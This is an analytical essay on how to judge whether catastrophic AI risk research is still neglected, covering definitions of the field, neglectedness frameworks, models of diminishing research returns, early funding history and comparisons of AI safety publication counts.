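# Measuring When Catastrophic AI Risk Research Stops Being Neglected

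## What does it mean for a research area to be neglected?

Catastrophic AI risk research is technical and policy work that aims to prevent AI from causing very large-scale harm. The harm could come from misuse, such as terrorists using an AI system to develop a weapon. It could also come from misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, or from people losing the ability to correct or shut down systems they depend on. Researchers study why models behave as they do, test them for dangerous abilities, look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and propose rules for governments and companies.

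Since about 2015, funders and career advisers have recommended research on catastrophic AI risk partly because so few people were doing it. Funding, staff and the number of papers have since grown many times over, so the argument may no longer hold. It is hard to check because people disagree about which research belongs to the area and use "neglected" in different ways.

### Where the area begins and ends

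Most counts use a wider label, AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two conceptions of the field. On the "Safety Conception", it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so it covers work on biased hiring software and privacy as well as bioterrorism. On the "Catastrophic Conception", it deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. They prefer the Safety Conception, partly because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach policymakers.

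They may well be right about how the field should organise itself. But the broad label makes neglect harder to measure, since a large budget for research on hiring software is little evidence that anyone is working on loss of control. Some methods do serve both purposes. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, could help uncover discrimination as well as deception.

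Capability research aims to make AI systems more capable, for example by developing a training method that needs less data. It can improve safety, but only as a by-product. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, therefore excludes work on general gains in accuracy or efficiency from its AI safety figures, though it acknowledges that accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

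The boundary on the other side is harder to draw. ETO would ordinarily count a paper showing that changing a few pixels in a photograph makes an image classifier mislabel it, and proposing a training method that makes the trick harder. ETO's definition covers research on ensuring that AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real use, and it lists adversarial inputs, explainability and bias among the qualifying topics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, with Serena Oduro) would exclude the pixel paper. The study used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers and reserved "AI safety" for work on highly capable systems, putting robustness and explanation for narrow models in a separate class.

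ETO's definition is broader than Silva's, but it doesn't cover everything Silva's does. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas and is less likely to count public policy papers, although both can matter a great deal to catastrophic AI risk research. Silva's safety class includes governance and policy.

The choice of which papers to count can greatly change the answer. Silva's safety class holds 2,182 papers, of which only 28 dealt mainly with keeping untrusted models under control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. The figure of 28 is better treated as a minimum, because interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of the class, and much of that work could reduce catastrophic risks too. Still, someone could cite the larger number to make the area look crowded or the smaller one to make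 it look empty.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

In the plainest sense, a research area is neglected if it receives few resources. People also use the word to mean that an area receives fewer resources than it deserves, or that one more researcher or dollar would do an unusual amount of good there, which economists call a high marginal return.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists three definitions that correspond roughly to these senses. All three come from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013) calls a cause uncrowded if adding resources would lead people to carry out more promising projects. *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) describes a neglected cause as one that you care about much more than society does. (The fit is loose here, since society can also underfund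 something because it has the facts wrong.) *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines neglectedness by how many people or dollars already go towards a problem.

Oesterheld argues that the effect of adding resources is what ultimately matters. People tend to use head counts and differences in values as proxies because they are easier to measure. Estimating marginal returns from a head count requires knowing how fast returns fall as an area grows, and the curve of diminishing returns can differ in scale and shape between areas. For example, a thousand researchers might do all the useful work on a small problem but make little progress on a large one.

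The 2014 note argues that differences in values should work as a proxy. Suppose society allocates its spending so that, by its own standards, the last dollar spent on each cause buys equal value. If you care ten times as much as society does about animal suffering, for example, a dollar spent on reducing it buys ten times as much value by your standards as a dollar spent elsewhere. The note adds that the relevant comparison is with the marginal funder, the one who cares least about the cause but still pays for it. If that funder already shares your values, the multiplier drops to one, even in a field with a small budget.

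An area can be neglected in one sense but not in another. Hardly anyone works on perpetual motion machines, but the field doesn't deserve more people, since another researcher would achieve nothing. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, gives a more realistic example. Almost nobody was working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. Šimčikas at first saw this as an advantage, but later came to see it as a disadvantage too, because whoever starts work on a new cause has to pay the set-up costs. Such a cause might deserve far more resources than it gets, even though the first dollar could do very little. A large field can also have fewer people than it deserves, for example if it employs 10,000 and could make good use of 50,000.

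### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual way to put these ideas to work is a framework with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours took it over from GiveWell Labs, the project that grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and calls the first two factors scale and solvability. The quantity of interest is the good that one more person or dollar would do. Since that is hard to estimate directly, 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

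good done / extra person or dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person or dollar)

Scale is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Solvability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. In practice, 80,000 Hours asks what doubling the resources would do. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100%, but solve only another 1% of a problem on which progress is slow. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases total resources, so it depends only on the resources already devoted to the problem.

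Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because the middle terms cancel. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, and "% increase in resources" is the denominator of solvability and the numerator of neglectedness.

Suppose that solving each 1% of a problem would save 1,000 lives, that 100 people work on it, and that increasing staff by 1% would solve another 0.1% of the problem. Adding one person increases staff by 1%, which saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 lives. If 1,000 people already worked on the problem, adding one would increase staff by only 0.1% and save 10 lives. This assumes that solvability stays the same as the field grows, which is true only if every doubling of resources adds equal progress (logarithmic returns, the pattern 80,000 Hours considers most likely).

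The forum essay *Against neglectedness* objects that terms which cancel can't add information, since one could just as well multiply and divide by any unrelated quantity. This is correct as algebra, but the split is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Neglectedness meets this condition because it is easier to count researchers than to estimate how much good the next one would do. Solvability remains largely a matter of judgement, and 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest factor to score. The essay also points out that the formula divides by zero when nobody has worked on a problem. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes towards any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

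Two cautions from 80,000 Hours apply to AI. The first is that scale and neglectedness have to be measured for the same problem. An analyst who bases scale on preventing human extinction, but counts every paper on robust image classifiers as work towards that goal, will make the area look more crowded than it is. The second is that having few people working on a problem is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons.

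The framework also doesn't define a point at which a problem stops being neglected. Its crowdedness score falls by two points with each tenfold increase in funding or staff. A problem with $10 million a year or 100 full-time staff scores 8, one with $100 million or 1,000 staff scores 6, and one with $1 billion or 10,000 staff scores 4.

### How neglect became an argument for working on AI risk

In early 2015 the field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of its main organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. That January the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Galef's *AI Conference* (2015) describes it as a meeting of leading AI developers and experts in economics, law and ethics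 to identify promising research directions. Many prominent AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, and Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a grants programme.

About 300 teams applied for a total of nearly $100 million. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute chose 37 projects in July to share about $7 million. Francesca Rossi, a grantee and the president of a major AI conference organisation, said the programme filled a gap in international research funding.

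GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) suggests that the gap between $100 million and $7 million is not a measure of unmet need. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the proposals were good overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the institute's information. Open Philanthropy's contribution of $1,186,000 was enough to fund every remaining proposal that the review panel considered among the strongest. So even in its first year of open grantmaking, a field with very little money had limited absorptive capacity, which is the amount of new money or staff a field can use well in a given time.

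80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) called work on the risks of superintelligent machines "mostly neglected", with total funding well under $10 million a year. The same year, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky argued at length in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the area was neglected. He noted that only a few organisations focused on the risks and that most AI research had other aims. He judged the amount of work "well short of what it productively could be" and thought some of the existing groups could use substantially more money.

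Karnofsky was in effect claiming that the area was neglected in all three senses, and in 2016 there was little need to separate them. Once money arrives, an area can be neglected in one sense but not another. He also wrote that he wasn't sure he would find very large grants to make that year, and that senior staff time was scarcer than funding.

At the time, GiveWell took seriously the counterargument that if the dangers were decades away, other people might do the most important work once the risks became clearer, making early efforts redundant. The case for starting early was that a mature research field takes years to build and that the technology might come sooner than expected.

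### Five indicators, and what saturation would mean

Five indicators could help show whether the area now has enough attention. Two measure inputs. Funding is the money spent on the work each year, and headcount is the number of people doing it, preferably in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person working full-time for a year. Publication counts measure output, the number of papers the field produces. The other two indicators concern results. Closure of open problems means finding accepted answers to research questions that had none. Marginal returns are the extra good that one more researcher-year or dollar achieves.

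Inputs are the easiest of these to count, but they directly measure only whether resources are few. Marginal returns are closest to what Oesterheld says matters, but nobody can determine them just from a budget or a publication database.

An area is saturated when further resources add little, which can happen while the problem remains unsolved. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria nets. The first nets go to the places with the most malaria and later ones go to people at lower risk. Once almost everyone has a net, buying more does little good, even though people can still catch malaria. Research on catastrophic AI risk could stall in a similar way if researchers ran out of good ideas or couldn't get access to the models they needed to study, while AI systems stayed as dangerous as before. Success would mean that the risk itself had fallen to an acceptable level. A saturated area can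 also become worth funding again if the problem remains, as malaria would if a promising vaccine appeared.

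## Why would the next researcher achieve less than the last?

80,000 Hours' crowdedness score assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources brings equal progress, so each new researcher adds less than the last. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons to expect this pattern in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015, first for a single problem and then for whole fields.

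### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose solving a problem takes a fixed number of researcher-years, D, and any less effort achieves nothing. If we knew D, a graph of progress against effort would be a single step. But for many research questions, such as how to prove an old conjecture, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. Expected progress is then a smooth curve, because each extra researcher-year has some chance of being the one that solves the problem.

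Cotton-Barratt proposes treating D as log-uniform over the plausible range, which means that it is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, then

chance of a solution by z researcher-years = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is the marginal return:

chance that the next researcher-year brings the solution = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

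If the difficulty is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, each tenfold rise in total effort adds one sixth to the chance of a solution. The first rise, from 1 to 10, takes 9 researcher-years, and the second takes 90. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, the next researcher-year adds about 1/(10 × 13.8), or 0.72 percentage points, once the total has reached 10. At 100 it adds about 1/(100 × 13.8), or 0.072 percentage points, a tenth as much.

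These are the chances before anyone starts. Someone who joins after 100 researcher-years also knows that the earlier work failed. That rules out the easy cases and makes each remaining one more likely, so the chance rises to 1/(z × ln(y/z)). The return at 100 researcher-years is then an eighth of the return at 10.

| Researcher-years so far | Chance of a solution by then | Chance from the next one, judged at the start | Chance from the next one, given failure so far |
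|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.72% | 0.87% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.072% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.0072% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.00072% | 0.0022% |

This result depends on the log-uniform assumption. If D were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000,000, each researcher-year would add the same one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem, and returns wouldn't diminish. That assumption is less neutral than it may sound, because it implies 90% confidence that the problem will take more than 100,000 researcher-years. Log-uniformity is a better fit for someone who has no idea how hard the problem is.

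The Pareto distribution, another common way to model ignorance, also makes the marginal return proportional to 1/z. A reader of the LessWrong version of the essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, asked why anyone should expect difficulties to follow that distribution. The question is fair because the argument is mostly about what we don't know.

The curve changes when we know something about how much work a solution takes. If it requires at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine work, any effort smaller than that has no chance of success. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps at that point.

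### A field of many unlike problems

A field might have ten problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten problems take about 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before but does no more good, as long as the harder problems aren't more valuable.

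Cotton-Barratt's general version of this argument assumes that the difficulty of problems is spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty and benefit are only weakly correlated, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. The last assumption may well fail for catastrophic AI risk. A reliable way to align very capable systems could be worth more than everything else in the field combined, and the single-problem model would then fit better.

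The pattern doesn't depend much on the order in which people tackle problems. Researchers who knew the difficulty and benefit of every problem would start with those offering the most benefit per unit of effort, and their returns would still be roughly logarithmic over the middle of the range. Researchers who knew neither might work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspects the gap is mostly an artefact, because the spreadsheet runs out of problems while new questions tend to arise as real fields grow. He also warns that the logarithmic approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of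 a field.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1997) had used the same name for an earlier version of the idea in *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications*. In *Rational allocation of resources to scientific research*, Patrick Suppes had also modelled each scientific sector's output as rising with the logarithm of the resources it received, an assumption he considered idealised "but not wholly unrealistic".

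The model in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) leads back to something like importance, tractability and neglectedness. It puts the benefit of a little more research at kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, k measures tractability and 1/z corresponds to neglectedness. Unless a problem is impossible or clearly out of reach for now, k depends mainly on the logarithm of how much more work the problem might need, so even a bad guess about difficulty changes the answer fairly little. If the model is right, a count of past effort can therefore be very informative.

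### Duplication, hiring and training

Researchers can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose three teams try independent approaches to the same question, each with a 10% chance of success. The first team adds 10 percentage points to the chance that somebody succeeds, the second adds 9 and the third 8.1. If the three approaches would all fail for the same reason, the second and third teams add almost nothing. *The simple economics of research portfolios* argues that society should still usually back several projects and tolerate some duplicated successes, because nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed.

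Fields also tend to use their best people and ideas first. The essay *Against neglectedness* accepts that organisations try to hire the strongest candidates early, but adds that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. For someone exceptionally well suited to a field, personal fit could matter more than crowding. In the comments, one reader pointed out that diminishing returns don't require newcomers to choose well. Even if newcomers pick projects at random, as more arrive, fewer of the best projects remain for someone who can recognise them.

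Newcomers also have to learn what others have already found. If preparation takes eight years of a 40-year career instead of four, 32 years remain for research instead of 36. Preparation should take less time in a young field than in an old one, and good textbooks or software can shorten it.

### When returns rise instead

Fixed costs are the simplest exception. Before donors could give to the most cost-effective health charities, somebody had to pay to identify them. The first dollars spent on that search saved nobody, but they made later donations more effective. *Against neglectedness* argues that such groundwork could matter a lot, since even in supposedly crowded fields, people are often unsure which projects are best.

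Growth can help in other ways too. *A formalization of negelectness* notes that researchers in a larger field can specialise, and that universities may start to offer courses only once a field reaches a certain size. It also warns against adding money and people together into one total. A field with plenty of money and few researchers may have little use for another dollar but badly need another researcher.

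In a competitive market, a firm with rising returns can expand and undercut its rivals until its returns start to fall. A research field faces no comparable pressure to expand, because donors may never learn that it is too small. But rising returns can't continue forever, if only because the chance of solving a problem can't exceed 100%.

The essay's main objection concerns "clustered value problems", which yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place. Examples include eradicating a disease and designing a safe AI system when any flaw could be disastrous. If the whole job takes a fixed number of hours, somebody has to do the hard parts, so each hour is worth as much as any other.

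Yet Cotton-Barratt's first model also assumes that work is worthless until it is complete, and still produces diminishing returns. The two arguments differ mainly in whether people know the total work required. If they do, a newcomer has the best odds of completing something useful by joining a nearly finished project. If the total could be anything from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, past effort without success is a sign that the problem is hard.

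The objection becomes stronger when a solution needs several parts. Suppose there are two, each with an independent log-uniform difficulty over the range used earlier, and researchers divide their time equally between them. The chance of finishing both is the square of the chance of finishing one. When effort on each part grows from 10 to 100 researcher-years, the marginal return falls to a fifth of its earlier level, instead of a tenth as it would with one part. With five parts, it rises by 60%. So if safety requires many separate advances, newcomers can achieve more after a field grows tenfold than they could before.

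In response to a draft of the essay, 80,000 Hours said that solvability is an elasticity, meaning it compares proportional changes. In the worked example, 1% more effort adds about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success whether the field has done 10 researcher-years or 100. If returns were rising, the elasticity would be higher in the larger field and would make up for its lower neglectedness. One commenter thought this removed many of the essay's objections, since an elasticity can describe any returns curve at any point. The author replied that calling solvability an elasticity doesn't fix the equation.

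The reply is right about the algebra, but as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes, the three-factor formula holds for every returns curve and so can't predict prospects by itself. A small headcount is evidence of a high marginal return only if we have some reason to think the elasticity is similar across fields.

Measuring the elasticity over a full doubling can also mislead. Another commenter imagined villagers who already receive $2,000 each. The next $1,000 would give each of them 3 units of well-being, and the $1,000 after that only 2. Averaging over the doubling to $4,000 gives 2.5 units per $1,000, which understates the benefit of the next $1,000.

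A cause may also be neglected because it is a bad idea. If all other donors shared your values and knew as much as you do, they would move money between causes until the last dollar did equal good in each. Funding levels would then be no guide to marginal returns among funded causes, and unfunded causes would be the worst. Real donors are less informed and less consistent, so neglect is some evidence of high marginal returns, but weaker evidence than you would expect from diminishing returns alone. One defence of using neglect, from the comments on *Against neglectedness*, is that people choose more rationally between projects within a cause than between causes.

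### What a deadline changes

An extra researcher mostly makes a solution arrive sooner if there is no deadline. When there is a deadline, the solution has to arrive in time, and whether it does depends on all the work people do before then.

Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that much of this work is worth more if it comes later. We are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so early researchers may choose the wrong risk, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Work that changes a field's direction, improves its skills or attracts more people is worth more if it comes early, perhaps ten times as much.

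Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that we don't know when the deadline is. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/x, where x is all the work done before the solution is needed, including work that nobody has started. Suppose a field will have done 600 researcher-years of work if advanced AI arrives early and 10,000 if it arrives late. An extra researcher-year then raises the chance of success about 17 times as much in the early case.

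Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years out, using estimates from colleagues. Their median guesses were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much total work. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 is 3.3, direct work aimed at the early case came out about three times as valuable. Under a second model, in which work today attracts more work later, work aimed at the later case came out slightly ahead. The guesses about total work alone ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much in the later case, so swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the conclusion.

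AI systems could themselves do much of the later work. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that strategy researchers should postpone questions that won't matter until their research capacity is 100 times greater. A commenter replied that, if returns to research are logarithmic, a topic with a 50% chance that later work will make today's work redundant should get half as much effort as an equally important topic without that risk, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth. So the prospect of a huge future workforce reduces the value of present work but rarely eliminates it.

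Some work also has to happen in sequence. If every step depends on the last, 100 researchers can't finish in one year what would take ten researchers ten years. Ord was least certain about this consideration, noting that business examples suggested delays of a couple of years at most. But sequential work could leave a field with enough people and too little time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. That range leaves room for slow projects such as founding a research field, though some of them may finish too late.

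### How credit spreads researchers across projects

A field can be crowded overall and still have neglected areas. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. If each chemist picks the method more likely to work, they all pick the same one and nobody tries the other.

Kitcher gives each method a return function, p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people using it, p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k is how quickly it responds to effort. In an example with 100 chemists, two methods have p of 60% and 30%, both have k of 0.1, and at most one can succeed. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. The best split, 53 to 47, raises this to 89%.

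Ambitious chemists can reach nearly the same result. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, each chemist weighs a method's chance of success against the number of people sharing it. With these numbers, they split about 68 to 32, and the community's chance of success is still about 89%. Somewhat too many choose the better method because each considers the average share of the prize instead of how much one more person would improve the chance of success.

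Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains science's practice of giving all the credit to whoever is first as a way of allocating researchers among programmes, and argues that it does so efficiently.

These incentives can fail when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. In Kitcher's second return function, each new worker adds more than the last until the method has half the people it can use, and then each adds less. If it can use 100, the first ten deliver under 3% of its potential, and the ten who bring the total from 40 to 50 deliver about 15%. In a large community where everyone uses one method, a researcher may gain nothing by switching alone, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. A large grant for a neglected agenda might have the same effect.

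The models also assume that researchers know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal payoffs and equal maximum chances of success. They rewarded each scientist for the difference that scientist made. With full information, enough scientists chose the harder project. When each could see only colleagues within 12 units on a 35-by-35 map, most chose the easier one. When they could see less than 7 units, nobody chose the harder one.

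### What an indicator would have to measure

If returns are logarithmic, progress per researcher falls from the start, even while a field is tiny, so a decline is weak evidence of saturation. Progress per doubling of total effort would be more informative. In the worked example, each doubling adds about five percentage points to the chance of success. If later doublings clearly added less than earlier ones, the field might be nearing its limits.

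Estimating how much less the next researcher would achieve requires a record of the cumulative effort on the relevant problems, with money and people counted separately, and a forecast of how much more work will happen before the deadline. The totals also need a breakdown by project, because the headcount is the same whether 500 people all work on one agenda or split evenly between two.

Research progress is hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) tested ways of estimating returns to research on US productivity, computer chess and other kinds of software, and found that statistical methods couldn't make up for poor measurements or uncertainty about the right model. Computer chess at least has ratings that show how much programs have improved. Catastrophic AI risk research has no agreed unit of progress, so anyone judging whether it is saturated must rely on substitutes such as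 the number of papers it produces.

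## What do publication counts show?

Long before anyone had counted AI safety papers, people used paper counts to argue that a topic was neglected. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that scholars had paid more attention to how dung flies live than to existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decade later he published a chart showing that searches of Scopus, a database of academic papers, returned more papers for "dung beetle", "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate" than for "human extinction". A Popular Science article, *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, described him as a bit high-handed for calling such topics less important.

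The result depends heavily on the search terms. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, a 2019 forum post, repeated the exercise on Google Scholar for papers since 2018 and found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction count to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding bare citations cut the beetle count to 1,080, fewer than for extinction. But in a sample of the papers, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with risks to humanity. According to the post, governments and others outside academia also probably spend far more on preventing extinction than on beetles.

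A search can also miss relevant work that uses different terms. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn et al., 2025) found that this literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to over 150 in 2023. About a quarter concerned AI, which would be roughly 40 documents in 2023. Nuclear war had surprisingly little coverage, possibly because nuclear security was an established field before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk". Similarly, a technical paper on deception by AI systems may never mention catastrophe, so several newer studies count AI safety papers instead.

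### Four counts of AI safety papers

The largest count comes from ETO, which defines safety broadly. Its analysts labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles from keywords and other clues. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on that set. They then ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database, with some false positives.

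ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000. Annual output grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but safety made up about 2% of AI research in both periods because the rest of AI was growing too. At five leading conferences, for example, the number of accepted papers rose from about 2,445 in 2017 to nearly 19,800 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

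*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes ETO's 2026 update, which covers 2019 to 2024. The announcement gives no total for safety articles, but ETO's country tables list 11,829 with American authors, a 21% share, so the total should be about 56,000. The announcement also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in all, of which safety would be about 2.8%.

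The two editions don't show that safety's share rose from 2% to nearly 3%, because the underlying data must have changed between them. In the previous edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The new edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew substantially between those years, yet the new American total is lower. ETO mentions improving its records of authors' affiliations.

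Silva used a narrower definition and a more selective set of papers, from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva used a DeepSeek model to pick out papers whose title or abstract suggested they might be about safety or ethics. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic, which cut the safety candidates by 31%. That left 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Accepted papers of all kinds nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, but that growth alone would have produced only about 100 safety papers in 2025.

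A separate tracker covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It counted 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3%), 744 in 2025 (6.1%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS, which accepted the most papers of the three in 2025. The tracker's results closely match Silva's, but this is weak confirmation because both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly identical definitions.

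*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports the highest share, based on a keyword search of titles and abstracts from the same three conferences and the main language processing conferences. The safety terms included "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", as well as terms for narrower topics such as fairness, hate speech and misinformation. Chalkidis and Søgaard found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total, up from about 600, or 9%, in 2022. They replaced some terms that produced false positives but couldn't check the results by hand, and they cared more about trends than exact numbers.

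| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier trained on rule-based labels | About 45,000 (2%) |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Work on highly capable systems | Language model, two passes | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Three-conference tracker | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2025 | Nearly the same as Silva's | Language model | 744 (6.1%) |
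| Chalkidis and Søgaard | The same three plus language processing conferences, 2025 | Very broad, including fairness, hate speech and factuality | Keyword search | Over 2,000 (12%) |

### How 2%, 6% and 12% can all be right

The difference in years alone explains much of the gap between ETO and Silva. ETO's 2% is an average for 2018 to 2023, before most of the growth at the big conferences, while Silva's 6.4% is for 2025. From 2020 to 2023, Silva's ten conferences accepted 34,617 papers, of which 320 (0.9%) were about safety, less than half of ETO's share.

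A lower share makes sense given the narrower definition, but the choice of venues matters too. ETO's total includes much applied work, such as the roughly 10% of AI articles that deal with medicine. If safety papers are rarer in applied work than at leading conferences, including it lowers ETO's percentage, while the broad definition raises it. The totals don't show how large each effect is.

Two projects labelled many of the same papers but often disagreed about which ones were safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped over 6,000 papers and treated robustness, uncertainty and verification as part of safety. Silva found 4,317 of these papers in the ten-conference collection. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of them as safety, but Silva's first pass agreed on only 27% of those. It put 31% under reliability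 and explanation, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The two projects also used different language models, so the definition of safety may not account for the whole difference.

The gap between 6% and 12% seems to have a similar cause. Chalkidis and Søgaard include fairness and hate speech, which Silva treats as ethics. At the machine learning and language processing conferences in 2025, Silva's safety and ethics papers together made up 10.6% of the total. Papers on factuality, which only Chalkidis and Søgaard count, could easily account for the rest of the gap. Matching totals wouldn't prove that the two searches picked the same papers, but the gap can be explained without assuming that either count is badly wrong.

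The choice of method also affects how fast the field seems to be growing. Between 2022 and 2025, the keyword share rose by a third, from 9% to 12%, while the three-conference tracker's share rose sixfold, from 1.0% to 6.1%. A broad category that already contains many papers on fairness and factuality will grow slowly even if a small part of it is growing very fast. The narrow counts are more useful for tracking research on catastrophic risk, because most of the relevant papers are in that small part.

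Labelling errors matter more for a narrow category. When Silva ran a second model on a sample, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time. But 2% of the whole collection is nearly 1,400 papers, more than the safety class for 2025. The errors seem to have largely cancelled out, since the second model would have kept 12.5% of papers instead of 12.1%. The models agreed only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. One author settled the disagreements by hand, but this couldn't reveal cases where both models made the same mistake.

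### How many of these papers bear on catastrophic risk?

The narrow counts still include work with little connection to catastrophe. Silva and the three-conference tracker both sort their safety papers by topic, so we can roughly estimate how much by dividing the topics into three groups.

The core group contains topics that mostly concern very capable, misused or misbehaving systems: control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, monitoring, multi-agent safety, auditing, governance and forecasting. It also includes scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check), agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave).

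The mixed group contains interpretability, alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards. A paper in this group might help people detect a scheming model, or only stop a chatbot from swearing. The remaining topics, mainly adversarial robustness and general tests of harmful output, count as irrelevant here, although some of those papers could help too.

| Assumption | Silva, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
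|---|---|---|
| Core topics only | 258 of 2,182 (12%) | 429 of 2,328 (18%) |
| Core topics and half of the mixed group | 1,111 (51%) | 1,229 (53%) |
| Core topics and all of the mixed group | 1,963 (90%) | 2,028 (87%) |

If the mix of topics in 2025 was the same as over the whole period, Silva's 1,282 safety papers for that year include about 150, 650 or 1,150 that bear on catastrophic risk. These counts are 0.8%, 3.2% and 5.7% of all accepted papers.

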